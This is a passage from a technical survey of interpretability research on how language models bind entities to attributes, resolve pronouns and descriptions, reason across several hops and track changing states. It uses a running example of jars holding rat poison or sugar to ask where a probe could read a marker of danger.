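The account also predicts *position independence*, meaning that the model should match labels regardless of where the activations are in the text. LLaMA models apply position inside attention, by rotating the queries and keys, and don't store it in the residual stream. The researchers could therefore change an activation's apparent position without changing the activation itself. They shifted the apparent positions of the activations for Alice and Bob one token at a time until the two had swapped places. If the model had been using position to pair people with countries, its answers should have flipped, but they hardly changed. Moving the countries had a small effect, because the model slightly favours whichever country seems to come later, regardless of which person the question is about.

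A further experiment changed the labels directly. Over 500 samples, Feng and Steinhardt computed

Δ = average activation at the second attribute − average activation at the first attribute

Averaging cancels out the particular countries and leaves Δ, the difference between the two labels. Adding Δ at "France" and subtracting it at "Thailand" swaps their labels without changing the countries. The researchers computed a similar difference for people. The table gives accuracy scored against the original text and corrected for the model's general preference for some answers over others.

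| Labels exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Between the countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Between the people | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Either exchange alone reverses nearly all the answers, and doing both restores the original answers, as expected if only the match between labels matters. Random vectors of the same length have almost no effect.

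The labels also worked outside the task they came from. With three people and three countries, where guessing gives 0.33, the model scored 0.88 with labels computed from similar texts about capitals, 0.80 with labels from texts about who likes which food, and 0.71 with labels from texts about coloured shapes. The larger models used the labels more consistently than the smaller ones.

Labels can also be too similar for a model to tell apart. When Feng and Steinhardt gave two pairs similar labels, LLaMA-13B's accuracy fell to around 50 per cent, which is chance level for two answers. It recovered when the labels were further apart. A model could therefore represent rat poison well and still lose track of which jar holds it.

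One of their tasks worked differently. A model saw two lettered options, "Positive" and "Negative", followed by a film review to classify. The activations at the end of each option contained the letter itself instead of an abstract label, which Feng and Steinhardt call *direct binding*. They showed this by copying activations between two texts that assigned the letters the opposite way round. Copying only the activations at "ative", the end of "Negative", and at the space after it changed almost all the answers, even though both texts have the same tokens there. This matters here because "dangerous" is an evaluation, like "positive" and "negative". If a text lists the blue jar as "dangerous" and the green one as "safe", a model might store "blue jar" directly at the word "dangerous", which would be a harm mark in the fullest sense, readable at a single word.

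### Labels that record order

Feng and Steinhardt left open what the labels consist of. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that the labels largely encode order. They used texts that put seven objects in seven lettered boxes and then asked what one box contains. They collected the activations at the box's letter in the question and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, the boxes' positions along one direction followed the order in which the text had introduced them. They call this an *ordering ID*. They found similar directions in Llama3, Qwen1.5 and Pythia models.

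To test whether the model uses the direction, Dai and colleagues pushed the activation for the first box along it in equal steps. In one text, the boxes held coffee, a stone, a map, a coat, a string, a watch and meat, in that order. Without a push, the model answered that the first box held the coffee. One step changed the answer to the stone, and two steps changed it to the map. The third step gave the map again, and the fourth gave the string, skipping the coat. Dai and colleagues explain that each place in the order covers a range along the direction, so a fixed step sometimes stays within a range or jumps over one. On average, the answer moved down the list as they pushed harder.

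To test whether the direction encoded a token's position in the text rather than the order of the boxes, the researchers put filler such as "I will find out that" before the list. This moves every box later in the text but keeps the boxes in the same order. Values along the direction correlated strongly with order and hardly at all with the amount of filler. This suggests that pages of recipes before the jars should not by themselves change which jar counts as first.

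In another test, they rewrote the texts so that the objects and boxes were scattered around and no object was in a box. The order values of objects and boxes still matched, only slightly less well. So the direction mainly encodes the order in which things are mentioned, and carries little information about whether the text relates them. If a text mentions rat poison and then a blue jar, without putting one in the other, both could get the same order value. A model that relied on order alone might then infer that the poison is in the jar.

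Models use more than order. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) found one set of directions for order in attention's queries and keys and another for the entity's identity. In the 2024 experiments, Dai and colleagues examined the box's letter in the question, not where the text first introduced it. They therefore showed what a later mention carries but not what the model stored at the first mention, a gap that matters for harm marks.

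### A grid of entities and relations

The same researchers filled part of this gap in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026). They studied Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on short stories in which each of three entities has up to four attributes. In one story, a boot is made in Mexico, designed in Jordan, exported to Turkey and banned in India. A single label for "boot" would not be enough to answer where it was designed, because all four countries would match.

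They numbered the entities and the relations in order of introduction, so Mexico was (1, 1) and Jordan was (1, 2). If a radio came next, its country of manufacture was (2, 1). They then trained a linear method to predict both numbers from the activation at each country's name in the story. It worked best in the middle layers, around layer 15, and needed only two to five directions. When they plotted the activations along the top two directions, the points formed a rough grid, with entities along one side and relations along the other. Each pair of numbers had its own region, or *cell*.

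R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, stayed around 0.95 across 13 arrangements of entities and relations. The researchers also removed or reordered some attributes of the second and third entities, while leaving the first entity's attributes unchanged. A method trained on the altered stories still predicted the numbers in the original ones with an R² of around 0.8, and vice versa. This suggests that an attribute's place in the grid depends more on when the story first introduced its relation than on where the attribute appears in its own sentence.

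Dai and colleagues tested whether the models use the grid by moving an attribute's activation around it. The model's score for that attribute was highest when the activation was in the attribute's own cell and fell smoothly as the activation moved away. Disturbing activations along the grid's directions greatly reduced accuracy, while equally large disturbances in random directions had little effect.

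The grid refines the earlier picture by giving each label two parts, one for the entity and one for the relation. The labels are also less abstract than Feng and Steinhardt's account suggests, because relations with similar meanings are close together. In stories about jobs, "works as" and "serves as" were near each other, as were "hates being" and "dislikes being", and the two pairs were far apart. If this holds more widely, "is contaminated with" and "contains" might give slightly different labels, and the label itself could carry a little information about danger.

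A method trained on one subject, such as cities, worked less well on another, such as jobs, until the researchers corrected for the average difference between the two. Someone who learned the grid from stories about boots and radios might therefore need to adjust it before applying it to stories about poison.

The grid still appeared when other stories separated an entity's mentions by talking about the other entities in between, though these stories were short paragraphs rather than pages of recipes. Some of the stories also refer to things as "it", but the researchers did not test pronouns separately. They also do not explain how a model determines what counts as an entity, or what happens when an attribute becomes an entity in its own right. That could easily happen in the kitchen, if the jar first holds poison and the poison later spills.

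There may be other coordinates. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) looks for one that records the setting in which an attribute holds. A model would need such a coordinate if someone in the text only imagined that the green jar held poison.

### The two jars

Suppose the text says, "The blue jar holds rat poison and stands on the top shelf. The green jar holds sugar and stands by the window." The following prediction is based on what models do with names and with neutral attributes.

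| Words | What training supplies | What the text supplies |
|---|---|---|
| blue jar | lids, glass, storage | first entity |
| rat poison | toxicity, rodents, bait | first entity, first relation |
| top shelf | height, kitchens | first entity, second relation |
| green jar | lids, glass, storage | second entity |
| sugar | sweetness, baking | second entity, first relation |
| window | light, glass | second entity, second relation |

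The activations at "blue jar" contain nothing about danger, so a probe for danger there should fail. The activations at "rat poison" encode the toxicity and an address, which is close to a harm mark. But the address only identifies the first entity, and the model needs the activations at "blue jar" to determine which jar that is. A monitor would therefore have to read both sets of activations to report that the blue jar is dangerous.

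In "Rat poison fills the blue jar", a model could represent the danger at the word "jar", but with binding IDs it wouldn't need to, because matching labels on "rat poison" and "jar" would be enough to link them. However, *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) reports that models collect information about a whole group of entities at the last one mentioned, which here would be the jar. If so, a probe for danger at "jar" might succeed on this sentence but fail on "The blue jar contains rat poison", even though the two sentences mean the same thing.

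None of these experiments tested whether models bind danger, toxicity or guilt to an entity. The attributes were countries, foods, jobs, shapes and household objects, and the closest examples were a boot banned in India and a man who hates his job. Extending the results to poison is therefore an inference, though the capitals task gives it some support. The text says only that Alice lives in the capital of France, so to answer "Paris" the model has to combine a link from the text with a fact from training. It would need the same two steps to connect a blue jar to rat poison and rat poison to toxicity. In a harder version, Feng and Steinhardt asked LLaMA-65B for Elizabeth's favourite colour, having told it only that she lives in the capital of France and that the person in Paris likes tan. Exchanging the labels lowered accuracy from between 0.73 and 0.79 to between 0.24 and 0.28, and exchanging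 them on both sides restored it. So the model can use a bound attribute in a further step of reasoning, as it would have to when using what it knows about a jar's contents to give advice about a cake.

Goel and colleagues found that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, harm features could lower the match between a question and the right answer. A dangerous attribute could therefore be labelled correctly and still be harder to retrieve than a harmless one. The model also may not use a label that researchers can read. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) read the roles of entities from the residual stream almost perfectly. Steering along the direction they had fitted changed what models reported about roles, but its effect on which entity the models bound was no larger than that of control interventions of the same strength.

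Feng and Steinhardt's exchange of labels would be a good way to test this. A researcher could exchange the labels at "rat poison" and "sugar" without changing the substances themselves. If the model binds danger as it binds countries, it should now warn against the green jar and allow the blue one. If it warns against both, a context-wide signal probably also affects its answers. The researcher would have to ask about both jars and let the model refuse, because a model that always chooses correctly between "poison" and "sugar" could still warn against the sugar unnecessarily.

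## How a later mention finds its referent

A label on "rat poison" is useful only if the model can match a later mention to it. "The blue jar" provides the link by repeating the name. How hard an indirect reference is to resolve depends on what clue it gives instead of the name.

### Kinds of indirect reference

Suppose again that the blue jar on the top shelf holds rat poison and the green jar by the window holds sugar.

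| Kind | Example | What the model needs |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun | "it" | which earlier thing fits the grammar and the sense |
| Plural | "them" | which earlier things form a group |
| Ordinal | "the first one" | the order in which the text introduced the jars |
| Description from the text | "the jar on the top shelf" | something the text said about one jar |
| Description that needs world knowledge | "the jar the colour of a clear sky" | a fact from training, then a match with the text |

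The kinds can overlap. In "the first one", "one" stands in for "jar", so the model has to work out what to count as well as where to start. "The jar that would kill a mouse" identifies the jar only by its danger, so a model that resolves the phrase properly must have used information about that danger.

With other kinds of mention, such as "it" or "the first one", a model can identify the right jar without carrying the information that it is dangerous to the mention. The model might copy a marker of the danger to those words, or it might carry the information only to the final token before the answer.

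### Pronouns and plurals

Dang and colleagues studied how models choose between "her" and "them". They generated 300 sentence openings like "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at" and another 300 in which a bike replaces the sister. "Them" is a natural way to continue the version with the sister. People don't usually wave at bikes, so the other version calls for "her". All the openings had the same number of tokens, which let the researchers swap activations position by position. They kept only the openings with a sister for which the model really did predict "them", and measured

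M = 100 × (P after patching − P before patching) / P before patching

where P is the probability of "them". Ordinary activation patching lets a change in one component spread through everything that comes after it. The researchers also used *path patching*, which holds the other components at their original values, so that only the direct effect of the patched one remains.

In Qwen3-1.7B, which has 28 layers, they found three groups of attention heads:

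- *Pronoun selection heads*, in layer 23, attend from the last word, "at", to the people the coming pronoun will refer to. Attention in this layer was the only attention that affected the output directly.
- *Plurality formation heads*, in earlier layers, supply the selection heads with information about the group. The strongest, in layer 17, attends to all of "Mary and her sister". When the sister is a bike, its attention stops at "her".
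- A *pronoun interpretation head*, in layer 13, attends from pronouns already in the text to the people they refer to. It accounted for about a quarter of the effect on the model's choice.

The model's choice depended on the selection heads' keys and values at "sister", and patching their query at "at" made no difference. The earlier noun therefore held the information about whether the sister could join a group, and the heads retrieved it at the last word. Qwen3-0.6B and GPT2-medium have similar heads.

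Most of this circuit helps the model choose the next pronoun in a short sentence. Choosing the right pronoun is a weaker test than examining the activation at a pronoun, because a model can correctly produce "them" even if the activation at "them" never contains any information about Mary. Only the interpretation head deals with pronouns that the model has already read. When the researchers added "them" to the end of an opening, this head attended from "them" to the whole phrase "Mary and her sister", with most weight on "sister" and "and". These attention weights show where the head reads from, but not what information it copies.

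If the head copies what it finds, information about danger could reach a pronoun, but only when the pronoun refers to the poison itself. In "She picked up the rat poison and put it away", the head would attend from "it" to "poison", where the model has already encoded toxicity. In a text that says "The blue jar holds rat poison" and later "She picked up the jar and put it away", the head would attend to "jar", which may have a label for the first entity and nothing about poison. After "the sugar and the rat poison", "them" would get a weighted average of both nouns, so it might carry a danger signal that doesn't show which of the two was dangerous. Since the last noun gets more weight, the signal might be weaker after "the rat poison and the sugar". Researchers could test these predictions with a probe.

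A model that reads left to right sometimes reaches a pronoun before the word that identifies its referent. In "She took the jar out of the box because it was leaking", that word is "leaking", so the activation at "it" cannot reflect it. The model has to combine the clue with the candidate nouns at "leaking" or later, and any information about danger would have to arrive there too. *Masked* models, which fill in a missing word, can read the text on both sides of it. *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding* (2023) traced how such models settle an ambiguous pronoun, and found heads that pass the deciding clue to the candidate nouns and then on to the missing word.

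### When another referent gets in the way

Texts usually mention several things that a pronoun could refer to. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) used texts that refer to a technician as "they", then to a customer as "she", and then leave a blank for the technician's pronoun. Earlier work on this task found that one sentence about another person lowered models' accuracy by 34 per cent, although humans make almost no mistakes.

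The researchers considered three ways for a model to fill the gap. It could retrieve the pronoun that the text bound to "technician", repeat the most recent pronoun (here "she"), or fall back on a stereotype and choose "he". To look for these mechanisms inside the model, they learned a rotation of the activation space that gathers each mechanism's information into a few dimensions, then swapped only those dimensions between two texts. They found all three mechanisms operating in parallel. Across the ten models they tested, a weighted mixture of the three accounted for 91 to 99.5 per cent of the choices.

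Binding and stereotype share a small set of heads that retrieve the occupation and the pronoun as a unit, while recency relies on many scattered heads that repeat the surface word. A model can therefore produce a pronoun by copying a nearby one, without retrieving anything about the person. This is another reason not to treat producing a pronoun as evidence that the model has identified a referent.

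A model biased towards recent mentions could attach the danger to the wrong jar. If "it" refers to the rat poison but the text mentions the sugar in between, the model might treat "it" as harmless. A model could also rely on something like a stereotype and treat any jar under the sink as dangerous, whatever the text says is in it.

### Pointers, addresses and payloads

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced from start to finish how a model gets from a question to a stored fact, something pronoun studies reveal little about. In a typical story, Bob fills one opaque container with beer and Carla fills another with coffee. The model then answers a question about what Bob or Carla believes a container holds.

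The researchers found a recurring pattern that they call a *lookback*. The model copies one piece of information, such as "second container", to two tokens. The copy at the earlier token is the *address*, and next to it is a *payload*, the information that may be useful later. The copy at the later token is the *pointer*. The pointer forms a query that matches the key formed from the address, and attention then brings the payload forward to the later token. The researchers suggest that models learn this because they process a story before they see any question about it, and storing facts with addresses prepares them for many possible questions without answering any in advance.

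Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, uses two lookbacks in a row. One finds which drink the question is about, and the other finds what that drink is.

| Layers | Token | What its activation holds |
|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | each character and container | its place in the order |
| 33–38 | each drink | the places of its character and container, as an address, and its own place, as a payload |
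| 34–52 | final token | the place of the correct drink |
| 52–56 | final token | attention fetches the drink |
| after 56 | final token | the drink |

The evidence for the third row comes from an intervention. The researchers took a story whose correct answer was "coffee" and a second story whose answer was "tea", with new drinks and with the characters and containers in the opposite order. They moved the activation at the final token from the second story into the first. When they did this after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases. When they did it between layers 34 and 52, the model consistently answered "beer", which was the answer to neither question. Beer had the same place in the first story as tea had in the second, so the activation at those layers must have held that place and not yet the drink.

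If a model retrieves rat poison in the same way, the final token contains no information about poison until about two-thirds of the way through the layers. Before that, it contains only something like "first contents", so a probe for danger would fail there even if the model was about to give the right warning. The words of the question would contain pointers, so "the first jar" would encode a place in the order but not danger. Tang and colleagues found something similar with their boxes, where probes at the box's name in the question could not yet read its contents.

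Another lookback is a partial exception. When a story says that Bob can see what Carla does, the model has to add Carla's knowledge to Bob's. Between layers 24 and 31, this lookback brings information about Carla to the words of the question and answer. So information about an entity can reach later words before the model settles its answer. But the researchers intervened on all these words together, so the result doesn't show whether any particular mention received the information.

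### Position, name and direct pointer

When a text mentions only two drinks, a model can find the right one from its position in the order. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger used lists of up to 20 groups, such as a person and what that person loves, and found that models supplement position with two other mechanisms.

The *positional* mechanism finds where in the list the item mentioned in the question appears, and returns the answer from that position. The *lexical* mechanism looks for the group that contains the name in the question, such as "Ann", and returns what goes with it. The *reflexive* mechanism follows a direct pointer to the answer. A model that reads from left to right needs this because, in "Tim loves tea", it processes "Tim" before it reaches "tea", so the activation at "Tim" cannot record that he loves tea. Instead, the model copies a pointer to "Tim" into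 the activation at "tea". When the question "Who loves tea?" mentions tea again, the model retrieves the pointer and follows it back to "Tim".

The three mechanisms usually give the same answer, so the researchers designed pairs of texts that make them give different answers. In the original text, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the other text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves, so the answer is "pie". The researchers moved the final token's activation from the other text into the original one, at the last layer before the model retrieves its answer.

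| What the moved activation carries | Answer in the original text |
|---|---|
| a position, "second" | jam |
| a name, "Ann" | ale |
| a pointer to "pie" | pie |
| nothing that affects retrieval | tea |

The answer "pie" is ambiguous, because the activation might already contain the answer instead of a pointer to it. To check, the researchers replaced "pie" in the other text with "cod", which the original text doesn't mention. The model did not answer "cod" at the same layer, but it did one layer later. So the activation at the earlier layer held a pointer, which had nothing to point to in the original text.

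In lists of 20 groups, position determined the answers for groups at the beginning and end, but only about 20 per cent of the answers for groups in the middle. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms determined much of the rest, and many of the remaining answers came from groups close to the right position. This may be because the activations for the first and last groups are easy to tell apart, while those for the middle groups overlap, and overlap more as the list gets longer. A position in the middle therefore narrows the answer to several nearby groups instead of one.

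The researchers wrote this as a formula for the score the model gives to group *i*:

score(i) = w_pos × N(i; p, σ(p)²) + w_lex × [i = l] + w_ref × [i = r]

Here *p*, *l* and *r* are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. Each square bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise, so the lexical and reflexive mechanisms each favour exactly one group. N is a bell curve centred on *p*, and its width σ is greatest for positions in the middle. The weights for the lexical and reflexive mechanisms also vary with the group's position. The formula, fitted to Gemma-2-2b's answers, reproduced the model's probabilities with a similarity of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. Position alone, treated as pointing to exactly one group, scored 0.44, which is worse than the 0.50 from giving every group the same probability. The same pattern appeared in nine models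 with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

### Ordinals and descriptions from the text

None of these experiments used ordinals, but they suggest which ones a model is likely to get wrong. "The seventh one" contains no name or attribute from the text, so the lexical mechanism has nothing to match and the model probably has to rely on position. If so, it should usually identify "the first jar" and "the last jar" correctly, but for "the seventh jar" in a row of twelve it should often pick the sixth or eighth. If the seventh jar holds the poison, the user may get advice that is correct for the jar next to it.

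This assumes that the word "seventh" produces the same kind of order information as a place in a list. Dai and colleagues could change a model's answer by pushing an activation along their order direction, but they didn't test whether an ordinal word shifts the activation along that direction. Even if it does, the activation at "the seventh one" would encode the item's position, and the information that the item is dangerous would reach only the final token.

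The question "Which box is the medicine in?" identifies a box by something the text said about it. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues stopped the final token from attending to "medicine" in the question, in layers 11 to 16 of Gemma-2-2b, accuracy fell from 98 to 37 per cent. It fell to 8 per cent when they also blocked attention to the word after "medicine". So most of the information the final token uses to retrieve the answer comes through the later mention.

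They then tested whether the later mention gets anything from the earlier text, and found that this depends on word order. If the answer comes before the queried word in its group, the model needs the reflexive pointer. Blocking the later mention from attending to the earlier occurrence of the same word, and to the token after it, lowered accuracy to 6 per cent. If the answer comes after the queried word, the model can rely mostly on the name. It was still right 90 per cent of the time when the later mention couldn't attend to any of the entities in the list.

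Suppose a text contains the sentence "The blue jar holds rat poison and stands on the top shelf" and, much later, a question about what the jar on the top shelf contains. "Poison" comes before "shelf" in that sentence, so the activation at the second "shelf" would probably pick up a pointer to "poison". The pointer would be more informative than an ordinal, and a researcher who knew what it looked like could use it to trace the reference. But the pointer need not contain any information about toxicity, so a probe for danger at the second "shelf" could still fail.

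### Descriptions that need world knowledge

Sometimes the text never names the thing that a description refers to. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to identify the performer as John Lennon and then his spouse as Yoko Ono. Researchers call Lennon the *bridge entity* and each step a *hop*. The reasoning is called *latent* when the model doesn't write out the steps.

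Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) checked in *Hopping Too Late* whether such models internally identify Lennon. They started with 82,020 two-hop queries and removed those that a model could answer with part of the query missing, since it might be guessing a famous name or relying on a loose association. They then read the activation at "Imagine", the last word of the description, using *Patchscopes*, which takes a separate prompt that describes a few well-known names and ends in a placeholder, "x". The activation from "Imagine" replaces the one at "x", and the model continues the text. If it describes John Lennon, the activation represented him.

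The bridge entity appeared in 41 to 78 per cent of cases, depending on the model and on whether it had answered the query correctly. When LLaMA 2 7B, which has 32 layers, answered correctly, the bridge entity first appeared at the end of the description at around layer 9, on average. It appeared at the final token at around layer 15, and the answer followed at around layer 16. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes the same order. The bridge entity is prominent at the word for the first relation by layer 5, and the answer begins to emerge at the word for the second relation only after that.

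This is the best evidence that a model can represent a referent at the later mention itself. If the model identifies "the powder that exterminators put down" as rat poison at the phrase's last word, the activation there could also encode toxicity, and a probe might detect it before anyone asks about a cake. But for "the jar the colour of a clear sky", knowledge of the sky only gets the model to "blue". It must then match this with the blue jar and look up the contents, presumably with the pointers it uses for other descriptions from the text.

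*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) reports a result that seems to conflict with this. In models trained on chains of up to four hops, only the last token consistently encoded every bridge entity. But the questions had the form "Who is the instructor of the teacher of [name]?" No token before the name can encode the bridge entities, and the name comes almost at the end, so few tokens besides the last could encode them.

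### Too late to be useful

A model can identify the right referent and still fail to use it. At each layer, a token can attend only to what earlier tokens have computed by that layer. If "Imagine" comes to encode Lennon at layer 20, later tokens can't use this at layer 10, however much text follows. Only the layers after 20 are left for retrieving who Lennon married.

When LLaMA 3 8B failed on queries for which it could recall both facts, the bridge entity appeared at around layer 12, compared with layer 9 when it succeeded. Biran and colleagues tested whether this delay caused the failures by *back-patching*. They copied an activation from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same token, then ran the model from there, so that more layers could process it. This corrected 32 to 66 per cent of the failures. That range overstates the practical benefit, because a failure counted as corrected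 if any pair of layers worked, and nobody would know in advance which pair to use.

*Back Attention* (2025) explains these failures in more detail. The model it examines has the knowledge for the second hop in layers 20 to 31. In failed cases, information about the bridge entity arrives at layer 28, so only the last few of these layers can use it. The model then tends to answer with the bridge entity itself. For example, when asked for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", it might answer "John Lennon".

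Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, tested how early in a model's layers the bridge entity has to be represented. At the end of a description such as "the country of citizenship of" some person, Shi replaced the activation with the one that the model computes for the country's actual name. Two Qwen models normally answered only 3 to 6 per cent of the test questions correctly. Replacing the activation in early-to-middle layers, such as layers 2 to 10 of the 28 in Qwen2.5-7B, raised this to between 20 and 26 per cent, compared with 22 to 34 per cent when the question included the country's name. Replacing the activation in late layers didn't help.

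On an easier set of questions, three models combined their own facts correctly a little over half the time. Inserting the name's activation helped here too, raising Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 51 to 68 per cent on a sentence-completion version. The activation at the end of a description is evidently a worse basis for the next step than the activation at a name, even when the model knows both facts. A description of rat poison may therefore convey its toxicity to the model less reliably than the words "rat poison" do.

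The order of the hops is less strict in longer chains. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, applied Patchscopes to questions of up to four hops. They found the usual order with two hops, but with four, the final answer became readable at the last token of Llama 3 8B at about layer 4, while the first bridge entity became readable only between layers 5 and 6, at the name that starts the chain. They argue that models recall many associated things at once, including likely answers, and that deeper layers then select among them. On this account, a correct answer doesn't prove that the model identified every referent along the way. If a question mentions an exterminator, a delivery and a locked cupboard, the model might warn the user because these words suggest poison, without having worked out which jar the question is about.

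### How well models manage without writing out the steps

Latent reasoning has improved quickly. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, tested models on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. The models had to answer immediately. GPT-4 got 9.7 per cent of the two-hop questions right, Claude Opus 4 got 31 per cent, and Gemini 3 Pro got 60 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro still got 34 per cent of the three-hop questions right.

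Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro achieved their scores with the help of filler, the numbers from 1 to 300, placed after each question in the prompt. Without it, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46 per cent on two hops and Opus 4 scored 17 per cent. Extra tokens don't add layers, so the filler cannot have let the models take more steps in sequence. It may have let them do more in parallel, such as making several attempts to look up the same fact.

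These facts all came from training, whereas a text about jars supplies at least one of the facts itself. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models could combine an invented fact with one they already knew, but not with another invented fact. If facts in a prompt behave similarly, the rat poison should be an easier case than the recalled sugar, because the sugar's location and danger both come from the text.

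Results with facts in the prompt are mixed. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gives models three birth years, three statements that someone was born in the same year as someone else, and a question about a birth year. Even with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training, no model reliably beat the 33.3 per cent expected from guessing. The largest models did slightly better than guessing, but mostly lost that advantage when 500 tokens of other text accompanied the facts. Greenblatt found that Claude Opus 4.5 could follow two or three hops perfectly through tables in the prompt if the prompt repeated the problem and the tables, but notes that this requires only exact string matching. Finding the referent of "the jar on the top shelf" may be more like the table task, since the phrase repeats words from the text, while "the jar she bought in the same year as the kettle" is more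 like the birth-year task.

A model that can write before it answers has an easier task. If it first writes "the first jar is the blue one, which holds rat poison", each of those words passes through all the layers, starting at the first, and the final token can attend to the word "poison" a few tokens back. Biran and colleagues expect such written reasoning to work far better than back-patching. Writing the reasoning out also turns the indirect reference into a direct one, so a monitor has a new mention of the poison to read.

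## Whether models keep a running record or work it out when asked

In the example so far, the blue jar holds rat poison throughout the text. In most texts, though, such details change. Someone might tip the poison into another jar, throw it out or buy a new packet. A model could keep a running record, updating what every jar holds after each sentence. Or it could store each change only at the point in the text where it is mentioned, and work out what a jar holds when asked.

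The difference matters for harm marks because later text can't change the activations at "rat poison". To clear a mark, the model has to counteract it with activations at a later token. If the model keeps a running record, later tokens hold the current state of the kitchen. Otherwise, they hold scattered information about individual changes, and the advice about the cake depends on how well the model combines that information at the end.

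### Seven boxes

Tang and colleagues used texts that open with a sentence listing what each of seven boxes holds, for example a peach in Box 1 and a clock and a jar in Box 2. Up to twelve operations follow, each of which puts a new object into a box, removes an object or moves one to another box. The text then stops at "Box 1 contains the", and the model has to complete the sentence with the right objects.

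They studied Gemma-2-2B, CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B, which have roughly 2, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Most of the detailed results come from CodeLlama-13B, which had extra training on program code. They repeated the main probes on the 70B model.

They trained three sets of linear probes on the activation at the final "the". The first set predicted which of the seven boxes, if any, held each of 100 possible objects. The second predicted only whether each object was in the queried box. For objects mentioned in the text, the first set was right less than 30 per cent of the time in CodeLlama-13B, while the second was right nearly 90 per cent of the time. The third set predicted very accurately whether the text had mentioned an object. The activation at the final token therefore carries some information about the whole text, but that information isn't organised by box.

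Only the queried box could be read, which suggests that the model gathered the relevant facts after the question named a box. A running record would have been complete before the question and would have covered Box 5 as well as Box 1.

The gap between 30 and 90 per cent exaggerates the contrast a little. Guessing gets about 12 per cent on the first task, which has eight possible answers, and 50 per cent on the second. A probe can also score well on the second task by usually answering no, because most objects in a text are not in the queried box. In the last layer, the probes for the queried box found 63 per cent of the objects that were in it, and 57 per cent of the objects they placed there were actually there.

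A model could also keep a record somewhere other than the final token. It might store a box's new contents at the end of each operation and retrieve the latest version when the question comes. Tang and colleagues looked for such records at the box number in every operation. Their probes found 29 per cent of the objects in the box, and only 13 per cent of the objects the probes placed there were actually in it. This test used only the last layer, whose output no later token can read, so it could have missed a record in the middle layers. Some related probes in earlier layers make that less likely. They could detect what an operation had just done to its own object, but did hardly better than chance at identifying the status of every object so far.

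The box's earlier and final contents became readable at around the same layers, as they would if the model combined the operations in parallel. The model therefore did not replay the operations one by one at the end either. If it had, the earlier contents should have become readable in earlier layers than the final contents.

A more serious worry is that CodeLlama-13B is poor at the task. Without worked examples in the prompt, it listed exactly the right objects less than 30 per cent of the time, even when the researchers left out empty boxes. Perhaps only models that track boxes badly do without a record. Llama-3.1-70B gave similar probe results, but the researchers probed it without worked examples too. Adding two examples to the prompt raised its accuracy after one operation on the queried box from 28.8 to 91.3 per cent.

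### What is readable after each sentence

Models that track changes well show much the same pattern with swaps. In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Gemma-2-9B answered perfectly when three boxes each held one object and the text swapped two of them. The experimenters transplanted activations from a text with a different arrangement, either at the full stop after the swap or at the colon just before the answer. The transplant had a small effect at the full stop, limited to the box in question, and a stronger effect at the colon, for all the boxes. So the model had recorded the swap before it reached the question, but not the resulting arrangement. It retrieved the object itself directly from where the text first mentioned it.

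Liu (2026), in *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, probed Qwen2.5-7B's representations at every full stop in a set of stories. In a typical story, Mary picks up a football in the kitchen and walks to the garden. The football is now in the garden, although the sentence about walking doesn't mention the football. A linear probe for objects' locations was right only 42.0 per cent of the time.

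Liu then trained one decoder to follow where each person was and another to follow who held each object. The decoders carried their answers forward from sentence to sentence, changing them when the model's activations indicated a change. A fixed rule did the rest:

location of an object = its holder's location if someone holds it, and otherwise its previous location

This got 98.1 per cent of locations right, or 97.3 per cent in a version that used only the text up to that point. When the decoders judged each sentence separately, with nothing carried forward, they got 46.2 per cent right. The comparison with the linear probe isn't quite fair, because the decoders were trained on information about people and holders that the probe never had. Still, the results most naturally suggest that the activation at a full stop shows what has just happened, and that most of the record was in Liu's program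 rather than the model.

### The remove tag

If a model gathers facts only when it reaches the question, it needs a way to leave out those that no longer hold. Putting an object into a box is easy to handle. Tang and colleagues found that the model retrieves the added object much as it retrieves one from the opening sentence, by its place in the order. Removal is harder because the sentence "Remove the jar from Box 2" mentions the jar again, but the jar must stay out of the answer.

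One experiment compared how CodeLlama-13B ranked the possible answers with and without a sentence saying that an object had been removed from a box, such as the jar from Box 2. Adding the sentence raised the scores of most objects in the text, but it raised the removed object's score much less, so that object fell in the ranking. It also fell, though not as far, when the question was about a *different* box. The model seemed to treat the jar as removed from every box, not just Box 2.

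To find what caused this, the researchers trained probes to classify each pairing of an object and a box as never there, there, or removed. In CodeLlama-13B, the probes could read the "removed" signal, or *remove tag*, at around layers 5 to 10, both at "jar" and, more accurately, at "2" in the sentence. The researchers then erased what the probes were reading in one layer, at one of those two places, and let the model answer.

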